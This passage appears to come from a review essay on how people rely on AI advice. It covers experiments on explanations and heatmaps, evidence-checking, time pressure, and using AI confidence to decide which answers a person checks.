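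Even absurd advice seemed to help. One adviser described the noble gases as "generous" and "noble and mild" in society, and accuracy rose by about 18 points with this style. Perhaps the absurdities made people examine the claims more closely, but they may also have made people answer "false" more often. Since 26 of the 40 claims were false, answering "false" every time would have given 65% accuracy, compared with participants' 56% before any advice.

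Each style also appeared with the same five claims every time, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims themselves. To measure how much good advice people reject, researchers would need to use equal numbers of true and false claims, vary which claims appear in which style, and report results for true and false claims separately.

### Explanations as a remedy

An explanation can help a reader judge an AI's answer if it gives her something to check; otherwise, it may only make the answer seem more credible. Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an answer from that of its explanation in an experiment with 27 people. Participants chose the missing panel in a visual pattern, then saw the AI's answer, and then either a written explanation or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. They could change their answer at each stage.

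| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved participants' accuracy. Their confidence rose only with the explanation, which did not make them more accurate. Participants had learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that figure held for these puzzles, they would have done much better by always accepting its answer. Relying on the AI too little was therefore a bigger problem than relying on it too much, and the explanations did not solve it.

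On the LSAT questions, by contrast, people who read the AI's explanations agreed with it more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI, but they left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. The paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy and for correcting mistakes, so one of the two may be a copying error.

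One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a written argument against the wording of an LSAT question, whereas an explanation of a visual puzzle may describe a pattern that isn't there. But the written explanations came from different models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 for the LSAT), so better explanations could account for some of the improvement.

Explanations can also lead readers to check less of the evidence. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people without a real explanation opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Checking less saved effort and did not significantly increase reliance on wrong verdicts. It could increase that reliance if an explanation misrepresented the documents and readers opened only one of them or neither.

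### Remedies for people in a hurry

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues suggest that people may accept an AI's output without checking it when a task demands more time and attention than they have. Remedies that require extra work may therefore fail when people need them most. Spending an extra 18 seconds on each of ten claims takes three minutes, but the patient at the pharmacy counter has only two.

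None of these experiments with AI advice tested a remedy both with and without a tight deadline. Warren and colleagues set a limit of five minutes per claim, but probably few participants ran out of time, since the whole study, including eight claims and a questionnaire, took them about 30 minutes on average.

Warren and colleagues' experiment suggests how to make checking quicker. They put the evidence on the same screen as the verdict, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that provided links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. However, Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics in the documents as a sign of credibility, so easy access to evidence can introduce new cues.

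Judging a claim's accuracy on first reading takes time, but it can be done before the time pressure begins. A person who has calmly judged an advertisement's claim may be less easily swayed when she hears it again in a busy shop. This is only a prediction, but the Mannheim experiments give it some support, since knowledge still helped people judge repeated statements when they had about a second to answer.

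A system could also decide when a person's judgement is worth using. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards how accurate a simple rule would have been on the visual puzzles. The rule would have accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI's two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when participants saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The rule would have followed 95.0% of the AI's right answers instead of 75.8%, but corrected 31.2% of the AI's mistakes instead of 37.5%. The researchers did not test it on new participants.

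Where mistakes are dangerous, a system could use its confidence to choose which answers a person should check. Suppose a pharmacist has 50 answers from an AI system, five of which are wrong, and needs a minute to check each one. If the system flags ten answers, including three of the wrong ones, she can find those three in ten minutes. If the flags are as uninformative as the percentages in Warren and colleagues' experiment, she will find only one on average, the same as if she picked ten at random.
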